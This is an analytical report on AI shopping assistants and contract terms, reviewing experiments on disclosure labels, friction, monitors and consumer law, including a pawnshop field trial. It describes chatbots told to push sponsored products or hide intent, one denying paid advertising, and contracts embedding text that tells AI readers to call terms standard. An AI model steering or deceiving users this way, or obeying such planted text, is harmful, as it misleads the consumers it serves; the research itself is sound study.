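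AI help of this kind reduces the cost of a bad agreement without making anyone less likely to accept it. If the 6.9 points applied to phone companies too, and relief meant a full refund of Contract F's $400 exit fee, help with the complaint would be worth about $28 on average to a customer who had paid the fee, compared with the $370 she lost by choosing F. The benefit might also shrink as polished complaints become common and companies get used to them. The data end in March 2024, so they don't cover how companies have adapted since.

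The database contains only people who complained. If a chatbot told someone like William that his contract allowed the fee and he gave up, he wouldn't appear in it. The figures also can't show how many people complained only because a chatbot made it easier. Either group could be larger than the group whose complaints succeeded because they were better written.

### Contracts written for automated readers

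Arbel himself raises the objection that companies could rewrite their contracts to get past smart readers if these tools became popular. Some existing contracts show how this might work. Spotify's terms first said that a dissatisfied user's only remedy was to uninstall the service, then capped damages at $30 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. A model that simplified the passage changed its legal meaning, and a company that benefits from such confusion has little reason to clear it up.

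The prediction experiments suggest more deliberate ways to mislead an assistant. A company could use a familiar-looking clause but change its effect with an unusual definition twenty pages later. It could put an attractive price in the first section and spread the extra charges over several others. It could also include text meant only for the software, such as an instruction to describe the terms as standard.

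Asking a second chatbot might not help much against such a contract. All six of Arbel and Hoffman's models failed on the same five of the 119 contracts, and their errors were correlated more generally. If one model misses a clause, the others are therefore more likely to miss it too. Researchers could measure the danger by asking lawyers to rewrite the same exit fee in ten ways designed to escape notice, then counting how many versions a current model reports correctly. A brief search found no such test.

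Companies with good terms would have the opposite incentive. If F's provider hid its exit fee in complicated definitions, G's provider could write "cancel at any time, no fee" plainly enough for any software to find. An assistant could then treat an unclear clause about leaving early as a bad sign, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer treats silence. It has an advantage over most buyers because it can use the fact that phone contracts usually cover exit fees, and can look for them even if the customer has never heard of one. A company caught hiding a charge could also face legal trouble where courts follow section 7 of the Restatement.

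Smart readers would improve terms for everyone only if many customers used them before signing and went elsewhere when warned. None of the trials here recorded a customer turning down a real contract. For now, there is a stronger case that smart readers will help a careful customer who gives the assistant the full contract than that they will improve terms across the market.

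## Experiments on disclosure

A customer who won't read ten pages of terms, or paste them into an assistant, might still choose well if someone told her the important facts. A phone company could tell her that it earns more when she picks Contract F, which gives her a reason to doubt its assistant but doesn't show her what is wrong with F. It could instead tell her about F's $400 exit fee, which she needs to know about, but that gives her no reason to suspect that the assistant has been downplaying the fee.

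Policymakers have relied heavily on disclosure, which means telling people about the adviser's interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found it in virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from conflicts of interest. The experiments give little reason to think disclosure is enough.

### Sponsored books

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). The system randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

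| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

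Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels reduced that increase by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts their effect between a 12-point reduction and a 1-point increase. Even a 12-point reduction would have left about 49% choosing a sponsored book. The labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which slightly weakens the comparison. The results didn't differ significantly between the five models.

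Participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who had noticed some named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of participants who used the persuading, unlabelled chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

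The score of 35.1% in the labelled group may understate how many people saw the labels, since some could have taken them for ordinary advertising and answered that they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's arguments.

The labels also did not cover the tactics that seem to have mattered most. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or had described them perfunctorily. The models chose their own tactics, so these associations may not be causal. If a phone company labels F as "Sponsored", the customer has a reason to discount the assistant's praise of F, but she may not realise that its caveats about G are part of the same sales pitch.

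The chatbot that concealed its intent sold sponsored books at a rate 14.8 percentage points lower than the one with a warning and labels, probably because it had to tone down its arguments. A company could therefore follow a labelling rule, keep an enthusiastic sales chatbot and sell more than a competitor whose chatbot hides its intent.

Finally, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 points with each of the three persuading chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

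People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds as often as those who hadn't, so they may have learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. But some people may have changed their minds because they disliked learning that they had been in a study of manipulation. The 3.2-point fall with the neutral chatbot, which had not tried to persuade anyone, suggests that this explains part of the change.

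The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so someone could ignore the label on a promising novel without losing anything. The same person might pay more attention to a label on a loan. The stakes were also low, since more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. In the fund experiment, one option was worse, but telling investors about the bank's bonus still had no clear effect.

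### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

A disclosure label can help only people who notice it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers, for example by recommending a brand in a meal plan. In their experiment, 179 people in the United States used a chatbot for about half an hour. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements marked by a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. In each group, some participants used GPT-4o and the others used GPT-3.5.

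About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the label, and only three or four clicked on it (the paper gives both numbers). About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and others told it to remove the product from their text. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise and had misled them with a "technically true thing". A denial like this leaves a disclosure link with little use.

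With GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements, and some mistook the product links for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality in the questionnaire, but still higher than the version without advertisements on credibility and helpfulness.

Each version had only about 30 users, so small differences in these ratings could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also measured what people thought of the chatbot and whether they felt influenced, but not which products they chose. Two of the researchers go beyond these findings in a 2026 article republished by The Media Online, writing that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products.

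The label made people somewhat less favourable towards the chatbot in this study, but barely changed what they chose in the book experiment. Both findings can be true, since research on human advisers has found that people may trust an adviser less and still follow the advice.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons for this. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. In moral licensing, they feel free to push harder because they have been honest about their interest.

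Suppose a contract is worth $100 to a customer.

1. Without disclosure, the adviser says it is worth $130. She takes off $10 because he is a salesman, and believes it is worth $120.
2. With disclosure, he says it is worth $170. She takes off $30 because she knows about his commission, and believes it is worth $140.

These invented numbers illustrate how a customer can become more sceptical and more mistaken at the same time. She would accept a price of $130 only after the disclosure, and would lose $30.

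Moral licensing seems unlikely to apply to a language model, unless the model has learned the pattern from human writing. Strategic exaggeration seems more plausible, because a company that lost sales after adding a label could rewrite its assistant's instructions to push harder. The book experiment couldn't test this, since the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people in both the labelled and unlabelled versions. The models used nearly the same tactics in both, except that with labels they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels therefore did not noticeably worsen the advice in that experiment, but we don't know how a company would respond to months of falling sales.

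Experiments on human advisers have produced mixed results on whether disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge this, and note that some laboratory results suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. However, they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is rarely that clear with a phone company's assistant. Contract F is cheaper for most people who stay, so a customer who learns about the commission may reasonably conclude that the recommendation is still sound.

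Competition might protect people better than disclosure in some cases. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This could apply to general assistants, since an unhappy user can switch from ChatGPT to Claude, but it applies less well to the assistant on a checkout page, which has no competitor there.

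### Pressure to please the adviser

Disclosure can also change the listener's behaviour for the worse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments. In the first, 120 pairs of strangers met at a research truck in Pittsburgh, and one person in each pair advised the other on which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A offered better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it.

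Some advisers got a die roll of their own whichever die the other person chose. The rest got one only if the other person chose the worse die, B. The researchers told some of these advisers not to mention their interest and had others disclose it in writing, including the words "I get a die-roll myself if you choose die B". The other person saw the full list of prizes and chose while the adviser watched.

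| Adviser's position | Listeners who chose the worse die |
|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 7% |
| Conflict, not disclosed | 42% |
| Conflict, disclosed | 76% |

Disclosure raised the share of bad choices by 34 percentage points. Advisers who disclosed were more likely to recommend die B (88% against 77%), but this difference could be due to chance. It also doesn't explain the result, because even among listeners whose adviser recommended B, compliance was 81% with disclosure and 53% without it. Listeners who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser.

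This is unusually good evidence about bad choices, because the prizes were real and nearly everyone agreed on which die was better. But the groups were small (52 listeners without disclosure and 41 with it), and people could lose at most a modest gift card or voucher. Someone who gives up a chance of a $20 voucher to be kind to a stranger might not sign a two-year contract for the same reason.

The pressure probably also depends on a person being present. The later experiments found less of it when listeners could decide in private or change their minds later, and when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser. A customer alone with a chatbot already decides in private. If the labels in the book experiment had made people feel obliged to comply, the share of sponsored choices should have risen, but it fell slightly. That is some evidence against the effect with AI, at least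 when the beneficiary is an anonymous publisher. The effect might still arise when a letting agent sends a tenant to "my assistant" and mentions his commission.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that after a disclosure, people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of dishonesty. Few users seem likely to fear insulting a shop's chatbot, although some people do form attachments to chatbots.

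Disclosure can also affect people who have no personal relationship with the adviser. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. It could carry over to chatbots more easily than social pressure does, because it works through text. A customer who reads that an assistant is the phone company's "official partner" may conclude that it is an expert on the contracts and forget that its advice may be biased towards selling them.

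### Six experiments on presenting terms

Telling people about the contract itself avoids some of these problems, because a $400 fee is part of the deal no matter who mentions it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six online experiments for the UK government, run between May and July 2018 with 7,953 people. None involved AI. In each experiment, people saw either ordinary terms or one of three redesigned versions, then answered eight questions about them.

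| Document | Effect on reading or understanding | Trust in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms | A short summary raised correct answers from 3.4 to about 4.6 out of 8 | No clear change |
| Shop's privacy policy | "Takes less than five minutes to read" raised the share who opened it from about 16% to 33% | No clear change |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Pop-up explanations raised scores by 8.9%, and a summary with icons by 6.8% | Lower with icons |
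| Social network's privacy policy | Icons lowered scores by 7.7% | No clear change |
| Monthly phone contract | No clear change from shorter text, emoji or a summary table | Higher with the summary table |
| Room-sharing site's terms | No clear change from simpler wording, examples or a slider showing cancellation charges | No clear change |

Summaries worked best for a simple purchase, a T-shirt, where four points covered most of what people needed. Longer documents were much harder to improve. Participants knew they would be asked questions and earned about 10p for each correct answer, so they probably read more carefully than real customers. Outside the experiment, a summary might help less if people ignore it, or more if it is the only part they read.

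The phone experiment is the closest to Contract F. The researchers cut the original terms from 1,440 words to about 700, and in one version they also put a table of seven key points at the top. People who saw the table scored 7.3% higher on the questions it answered and 6.9% lower on the questions it didn't, so their overall scores barely changed. Yet they trusted the company more and felt more confident that they understood the contract. These were secondary results among many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

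A company usually decides what goes into its own summary. If F's provider left out the exit fee, customers might be less likely to know about the fee and yet trust the provider more.

In the room-sharing experiment, people could move a slider to see how the cancellation charge changed as the check-in date approached. The slider didn't improve their answers, even to the questions about cancellation. This suggests that better design may not be enough to help people understand an exit fee, even when the design seems well suited to explaining it.

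### Clear terms and trust

Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?* describes five studies by Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples on plain-language summaries of the terms of online services. On the whole, people trusted companies that provided summaries more, and were more willing to share personal information with them. The researchers distinguish the gesture of providing a summary, which people see as a sign that the company is on their side, from the summary's content. Someone who learns from a summary that a company can use her data however it likes has a good reason to trust it less.

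The two effects may explain why the British results pointed in different directions. The icons on the price comparison site included a pound sign, and the Behavioural Insights Team suggests that this made people realise the company could earn money from their data. The phone company's table may not have contained anything as unwelcome, in which case people would have responded only to the gesture of disclosure.

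Dagogo-Jack and Samples worry that companies will use friendly summaries to seem trustworthy without changing their terms. An assistant that offers to explain the contract may seem even more trustworthy, because it is patient and answers questions. If the assistant acts for the seller, customers may trust the seller more even when they haven't asked about the clauses that matter.

### Understanding more and signing anyway

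Better understanding helps people avoid unfavourable agreements only if they act on it and the disclosure doesn't also make them more willing to sign. In an example with invented figures, F costs more on average than G for customers with a 40% chance of leaving early.

| | No summary | Summary | Summary that also raises trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the exit fee | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Sign F if they know about it | 30% | 30% | 45% |
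| Sign F if they don't | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| **Sign F overall** | **60%** | **50%** | **63%** |

In the last column, 1.5 times as many people know about the fee as with no summary, but more of them sign. If a study measured only understanding, both summaries would appear equally successful.

The British experiments can't show which column is more realistic. In the first three, participants had to tick a box accepting the terms or privacy policy before they could reach the questions, so nobody could refuse and continue. The closest measure of acceptance was how likely people said they were to use the company. In the phone experiment, the summary table raised that likelihood slightly. People who understood the contract better were less interested in signing it, but the Behavioural Insights Team warns against reading much into that correlation.

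If a pound sign makes people suspicious of every company that displays one, some people will also turn down good services, and honest companies will have a reason to avoid the clearest design.

### What a more useful disclosure would say

A notice for Contract F could read: "We earn $60 more if you choose F than if you choose G. F saves you $120 if you stay for two years, but costs you $370 more if you leave after six months." The $60 is invented and the other figures come from the earlier example. The customer learns which choice earns the company more and how strong its motive is, which she would not learn from a general warning about sponsorship. She also learns what the worst clause could cost her and what she would save in return. If the notice left out the saving, it might scare off people who are almost certain to stay.

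None of the experiments above tested such a notice as a whole, and the results for its parts are mixed at best:

- **Which choice pays the adviser.** The labels in the book experiment identified every promoted book and had little effect.
- **What the adviser earns.** The advisers in Pittsburgh disclosed both the choice that paid them and the reward, and far more people made the worse choice. But they did so in person.
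- **The cost of the worst clause.** The slider showed cancellation charges in detail and didn't improve understanding. It left people to find the relevant charge themselves, though, whereas the notice for F states it in one sentence.

The Pittsburgh research suggests that someone other than the adviser should deliver the notice, for example through a standard box on the checkout page that the assistant can't reword. Users in Tang and colleagues' study preferred to ask the chatbot, so the assistant should also give the figures from the notice when a customer asks whether anyone is paying it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, goes further and argues that policy should resolve conflicts of interest instead of merely revealing them. For AI, Salvi and colleagues suggest separating an assistant's recommendations from its operator's commercial goals.

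The $10 version of F and G could test the full notice cheaply. An assistant would promote F to everyone, and participants would see no notice, a "Sponsored" label or the full notice. Half would have a 40% chance of leaving early, which would make F a bad choice for them, and half would have a 10% chance, which would make it a good one. If 60% of the first half chose F without a notice, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 385 people in each of the six groups, or 2,310 in total. A useful notice would reduce the share choosing F in the first half and barely change it in the second. If the share fell equally in both halves, the notice would only have made people wary of F.

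## Delay, added steps and limits on the terms themselves

A customer can read a clear notice about Contract F's $400 exit fee and click "I agree" two seconds later. A delay or an extra step (friction) is supposed to make her use what she has read. The evidence that friction works is patchy. In the best field experiment on contracts, most people who had just explained the terms aloud still chose the more expensive contract. A law can also limit the terms themselves, which protects customers who ignore every warning but removes an option some customers want.

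### Waiting periods and the right to withdraw

A waiting period puts time between the conversation and the decision. In a day, the customer may lose some of her enthusiasm for F or talk to a friend who once paid an exit fee. No trial appears to have tested such a wait after AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites security research in which screens that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But a short block mainly gets people to read a warning, while a day's wait is meant to let them cool off.

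A keen customer loses almost nothing by waiting a day for a phone contract, but a tenant who waits could lose the flat to somebody else, and a person who needs cash today can't wait at all. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) surveyed pawnshop customers in Mexico City for *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, and 89% said they were borrowing because of an emergency. If every purchase came with the same wait, people would probably also start treating it like a delivery time and stop using it to reconsider.

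A right to withdraw lets people sign at once and change their minds later. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can cancel most contracts they make online or by phone within 14 days without giving a reason, although the right doesn't cover home leases. For customers who are sure they want the contract, the right costs little beyond whatever sellers add to their prices to cover cancellations.

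But the customer has to notice her mistake within those two weeks. If she signed F without hearing about the exit fee, she probably still won't know about it on day 14. Even if she does, she won't find out whether she is moving abroad until about month 6. A message on day 10 stating the fee might help, unless the company already sends her so many messages that she deletes them unread.

### Questions and restatement

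A checkout page could include the question "What would you pay in total if you left after six months?" and block the sale until the customer answered $580. To answer correctly, she would have to find the exit fee and add it to six monthly bills. F's provider would probably prefer to ask whether the contract has a minimum term. People who face such questions at every checkout may also learn to guess until the sale goes through, or to paste the question into a chatbot.

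Nobody seems to have measured how much a question like this changes what people sign. Advice can still sway people who answer correctly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had all answered comprehension questions correctly before the chatbot changed some of their choices.

Restating a term in one's own words is harder to fake, at least in person. In the pawnshop experiment, staff spent three to five minutes explaining the contract, asked the customer to explain it back, and corrected any misunderstandings. Pawning an item normally takes less than ten minutes, so this substantially delayed people who already knew what they wanted. It would also take up to eight hours of staff time a day in a shop with 100 daily customers.

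An assistant could run the same check much more cheaply. But an assistant working for F's provider might accept "there's a small fee in some cases" as a good enough answer. A regular customer might also memorise a sentence that passes the check.

### Thinking before the assistant answers

Researchers call steps that interrupt quick, automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" make people stop and consider alternatives. An AI assistant can do something similar by withholding its recommendation until the user has committed to a judgement.

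*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early paper on the method with AI, concluded that it can reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI advice even when it is wrong. The paper also cites an earlier controlled trial in medicine in which such strategies failed to reduce bias in diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people in this research often found the most effective steps frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

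Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to skip a contract's terms. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with contracts.

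Before asking for advice on a contract, the customer could write down how likely she is to leave early and which contract she prefers. She should tell the assistant only how likely she is to leave. Comparing F with G requires her 40% chance of moving, but telling the assistant that she prefers F may lead it to produce reasons to agree with her.

Committing to a view has its own risk, because someone who has written "F" may then defend it even when the advice is better. The step protects her only when her first judgement is better than the advice. It takes a few seconds, but someone who has to do it for every contract may end up typing any number that lets her continue.

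### A second assistant that watches the first

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built an independent monitor and tested it on 150 people. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot scripted to make ten manipulative moves. In one, it warmly described a hotel that was lower rated and more expensive than a nearby alternative, and gave the alternative one plain sentence. Participants made a choice after each move, so the researchers could count how often they went along with the chatbot.

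A separate model checked every reply, and when it flagged possible manipulation, an animated dog barked and showed a warning. Some participants could dismiss the warning, while others had to write a response before continuing. Two other groups instead got a briefing on manipulation before the chat, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

| Group | Went along with the manipulative suggestions |
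|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written response | 63.0% |

The researchers had predicted that requiring a written response to the warning would work best. The results didn't differ significantly from those with no monitor or with warnings people could dismiss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that forcing people to write makes a warning worse, but it gives companies little reason to impose the extra work. Neither briefing significantly reduced compliance.

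The 18-point drop needs repeating because each group had about 30 people. It also doesn't mean that decisions improved by 18 points, because the researchers counted both choosing the worse hotel and accepting a suggestion that followed a compliment as compliance. Choosing the worse hotel was a mistake on the facts participants could check, but accepting the suggestion could be sensible. The warnings may have made some people warier of everything the chatbot suggested.

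Few participants seemed to recognise the manipulation. All of them could flag suspicious replies, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and accepted 77% of the suggestions in them.

The monitor saw only the chat. If an assistant promoted F using true statements but left out the exit fee, a monitor like this might find nothing wrong. To protect someone signing a contract, the monitor would also have to read the contract and check what the assistant hadn't mentioned.

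Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, though changing the warnings' appearance slows the decline, and that people are more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts a task. A single session can't show how participants would have treated the dog after six months. One warning just before signing, about the clause that could cost the most, would probably stay effective for longer than a warning after every doubtful sentence.

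The customer could also ask another assistant for a second opinion. Suppose each assistant misses an important clause 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But Arbel and Hoffman found that language models tend to fail on the same contracts. If the second assistant misses half of the clauses that the first one misses, both miss a clause 5% of the time.

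Getting a second opinion from another assistant takes a few minutes and may add pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs. Because of this possible pressure, the experiment measured how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, as well as their overall accuracy. When two assistants call a fee normal, a tenant may find it harder to trust her correct impression that it is high. She may also stop asking the second assistant if it has agreed with the first on every previous contract.

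### What well-informed pawnshop customers chose

The pawnshop experiment shows what people choose after someone has carefully explained a contract to them, although it involved no AI. It ran in six branches of a Mexican lender in 2012 and covered 6,304 loans. A customer who pawned gold worth 1,000 pesos received 700 pesos at 7% interest a month. If she repaid on the last day of the three-month term, she paid about 158 pesos in interest. If she defaulted, she lost at least 300 pesos, because the lender kept the gold and any payments she had made.

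Under the standard contract, customers could pay whenever they liked before the deadline. DiTraglia and colleagues designed a "structured" contract that had the same interest rate and term but required three equal monthly payments and charged a fee of 2% of any late payment. Each day, a computer randomly assigned branches to offer only the standard contract, only the structured one, or a choice between them.

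| | Standard only | Choice | Structured only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the structured contract | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Defaulted | 44% | 40% | 36% |
| Average cost to the borrower, in pesos | 942 | 931 | 759 |

Requiring the structured contract cut borrowers' costs by 183 pesos, or 19% (95% confidence interval 83 to 283 pesos), and defaults by 7.7 percentage points. Offering it as an option made no clear difference to costs because few borrowers chose it.

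Perhaps the 89% who declined knew that they wouldn't benefit. The three groups make it possible to check:

1. People who would choose the structured contract got it in both the choice group and the structured-only group, so they don't contribute to the difference between those groups.
2. That difference, 171 pesos, therefore comes from the 89% who would decline the structured contract if they could.
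3. Those people saved an average of 171 / 0.89, or about 192 pesos, when they had no choice.

The calculation assumes that the structured contract works the same way whether someone chooses it or has to take it, which seems reasonable here. By this calculation, the people who turned down the contract would, on average, have saved about as much as everyone else.

DiTraglia and colleagues favour overconfidence as the explanation. Borrowers put their chance of getting the gold back at 92% on average, but only 54% of those surveyed in the standard group avoided default. Someone who is sure she will repay sees no need for a contract that helps people repay. Overconfidence would also explain why restating the terms wasn't enough, since a customer can state F's exit fee correctly and still misjudge how likely she is to move.

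The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The savings among people who declined were concentrated in those who had been certain of repaying (216 pesos, against 46 for the others), but the difference could be due to chance, and certainty didn't predict who chose the structured contract. Borrowers were also told only the terms. Nobody could tell them the structured contract would save them money, because the experiment was still testing that.

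Around 96% of surveyed customers took out a loan after learning the terms, whichever contract they were offered. Once people have walked into a pawnshop with their jewellery, it may be too late for an explanation to change whether they sign.

The researchers also tested a signed personal promise to pay every month, with no fee for breaking it. A third of customers signed it when it was optional. When it was compulsory, costs fell by only 18 pesos, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 142 to a rise of 106. A commitment with no consequences may do little, even when people have to sign it.

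### The objection to mandates

Mandates remove choices that some people want for good reasons. A borrower who expects to be paid in month three might reasonably refuse monthly payments. Making the structured contract compulsory would also harm borrowers who never pay early but eventually recover their gold, because they would owe late fees and get nothing in return.

It is unclear how many borrowers lose money, because nobody can observe the same loan under both contracts. Without further assumptions, the data show only that at least 28% of borrowers saved money. DiTraglia and colleagues used survey answers to predict savings, and predicted a loss for only about 1% of those who would have declined the structured contract. However, people with identical answers can still fare differently. The average saving falls to 107 pesos if borrowers must borrow elsewhere at 7% a month to pay early, and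 none of these figures includes the stress of meeting a deadline.

The objection is stronger when people can predict their own behaviour. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study of American payday loans by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. Only 3% of those loans ended in default, and borrowers' predictions of whether they would borrow again were within four percentage points of the actual rate. Allcott and colleagues concluded that a ban or tighter limits on loan size were unlikely to make borrowers better off.

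Limits on terms can also raise prices. Suppose a law halves F's exit fee to $200, and F's 100 customers are the same mix as before, 70 with a 10% chance of leaving after month 6 and 30 with a 40% chance. On average, 19 leave, so the provider loses $3,800 in fees. It can recover this by charging everyone about $1.85 more a month.

| Average cost | F with a $400 fee | F with a $200 fee, same price | F with a $200 fee, higher price | G |
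|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of leaving | $706 | $686 | $727 | $777 |
| 40% chance of leaving | $664 | $584 | $615 | $588 |

If the provider can't raise its price, the cap helps all customers, and F becomes slightly cheaper than G even for the customer with a 40% chance of leaving. If the provider raises its price enough to recover the whole loss, customers likely to leave gain $49 each and the others pay $21 more. Some people may think that's fair, especially if those who leave tend to be poorer or had underestimated their chance of leaving. But it transfers money from one group of customers to another, and regulators should estimate how much before they set a cap.

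A compromise would be to make the safer contract the default and let people opt out. The pawnshop experiment didn't test this. Such a rule might keep many of the savings, since people often stick with a default, but a lender that earns more when borrowers fail to repay would have a reason to persuade customers to opt out, and could use a chatbot to do it.

### Laws that can apply when every statement is true

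An honest-sounding assistant that leaves out F's exit fee doesn't necessarily escape the law.

| Rule | What a court or regulator considers | Can it apply if every statement was true? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Contract Terms Directive | Whether a standard term creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith | Yes, because the term can be unfair whatever anyone said |
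| US unconscionability | Whether the terms, and the way the seller obtained agreement, were extremely unfair | Yes, but courts rarely apply it |
| EU rules on unfair commercial practices | Whether a trader's presentation or omission is likely to mislead the average consumer | Yes, explicitly |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Whether an AI system manipulates people in a way likely to cause significant harm | Yes, if the harm is large enough |

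Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those requiring a disproportionately high payment from a consumer who fails to meet her obligations. F's fee for leaving is $400 even if only one $30 payment remains, which might help her argue that it is disproportionate. The provider could reply that the fee is part of the price, and courts generally can't review a price stated in plain language. The directive is useful here mainly because it applies equally whether a steered chatbot, a flattering one or nobody encouraged her to sign.

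American courts can sometimes reach a similar result. Wilkinson-Ryan describes the Walker-Thomas Furniture case, in which a shop sold home goods on a complicated instalment plan. The term was in the contract and the customers didn't claim that the salesmen explicitly lied, but the shop's way of selling was unfair. But an ordinary $400 exit fee probably isn't extreme enough to count as unconscionable.

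The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive best fits cases of selective truth. It covers presentations that deceive people even if the information is factually correct, as well as omissions of important facts. A phone company could break it if its assistant praised F's price but didn't mention the fee. Like section 7 of the Restatement, it probably doesn't apply to an independent assistant that merely agreed with her.

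Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot instructed to hide the exit fee might meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because a customer who leaves after six months pays only $370 more under F than under G. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that $76 lost by each of a million customers is enough, but it isn't clear that small losses can be added up in this way. An assistant that nobody designed to mislead people would probably fall outside the ban.

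### Where the new rules stand

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains that it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keep the rules on misleading actions and omissions, so consumers would still be protected against selective truth. The proposal would also ban "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate or deceive consumers. The European Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on it, and there is no timeline, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

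One part of the proposal would let people add a confirmation step to purchases by AI agents. When someone first uses an agent that can conclude contracts for them, the business would have to ask whether they want to confirm every contract, none, or only certain types, such as those above a set price. People who confirm every contract may soon do so as automatically as they now click "I agree", while those who confirm only long or expensive ones might pay more attention to each.

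The proposal would also let people switch off addictive design features, but some members of the European Parliament object that this leaves too much to the user. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member, who says the Commission is again placing all the responsibility on users. Her political group wants such features to be off by default. The pawnshop results give her argument some support, since most people who would have saved money under the safer contract didn't choose it.

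In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, largely because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis. The ruling revived a 1973 rule that doesn't cover most modern subscriptions, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026). The FTC restarted the rulemaking process in March 2026 by asking for public comments, but doesn't appear to have proposed a new rule since.

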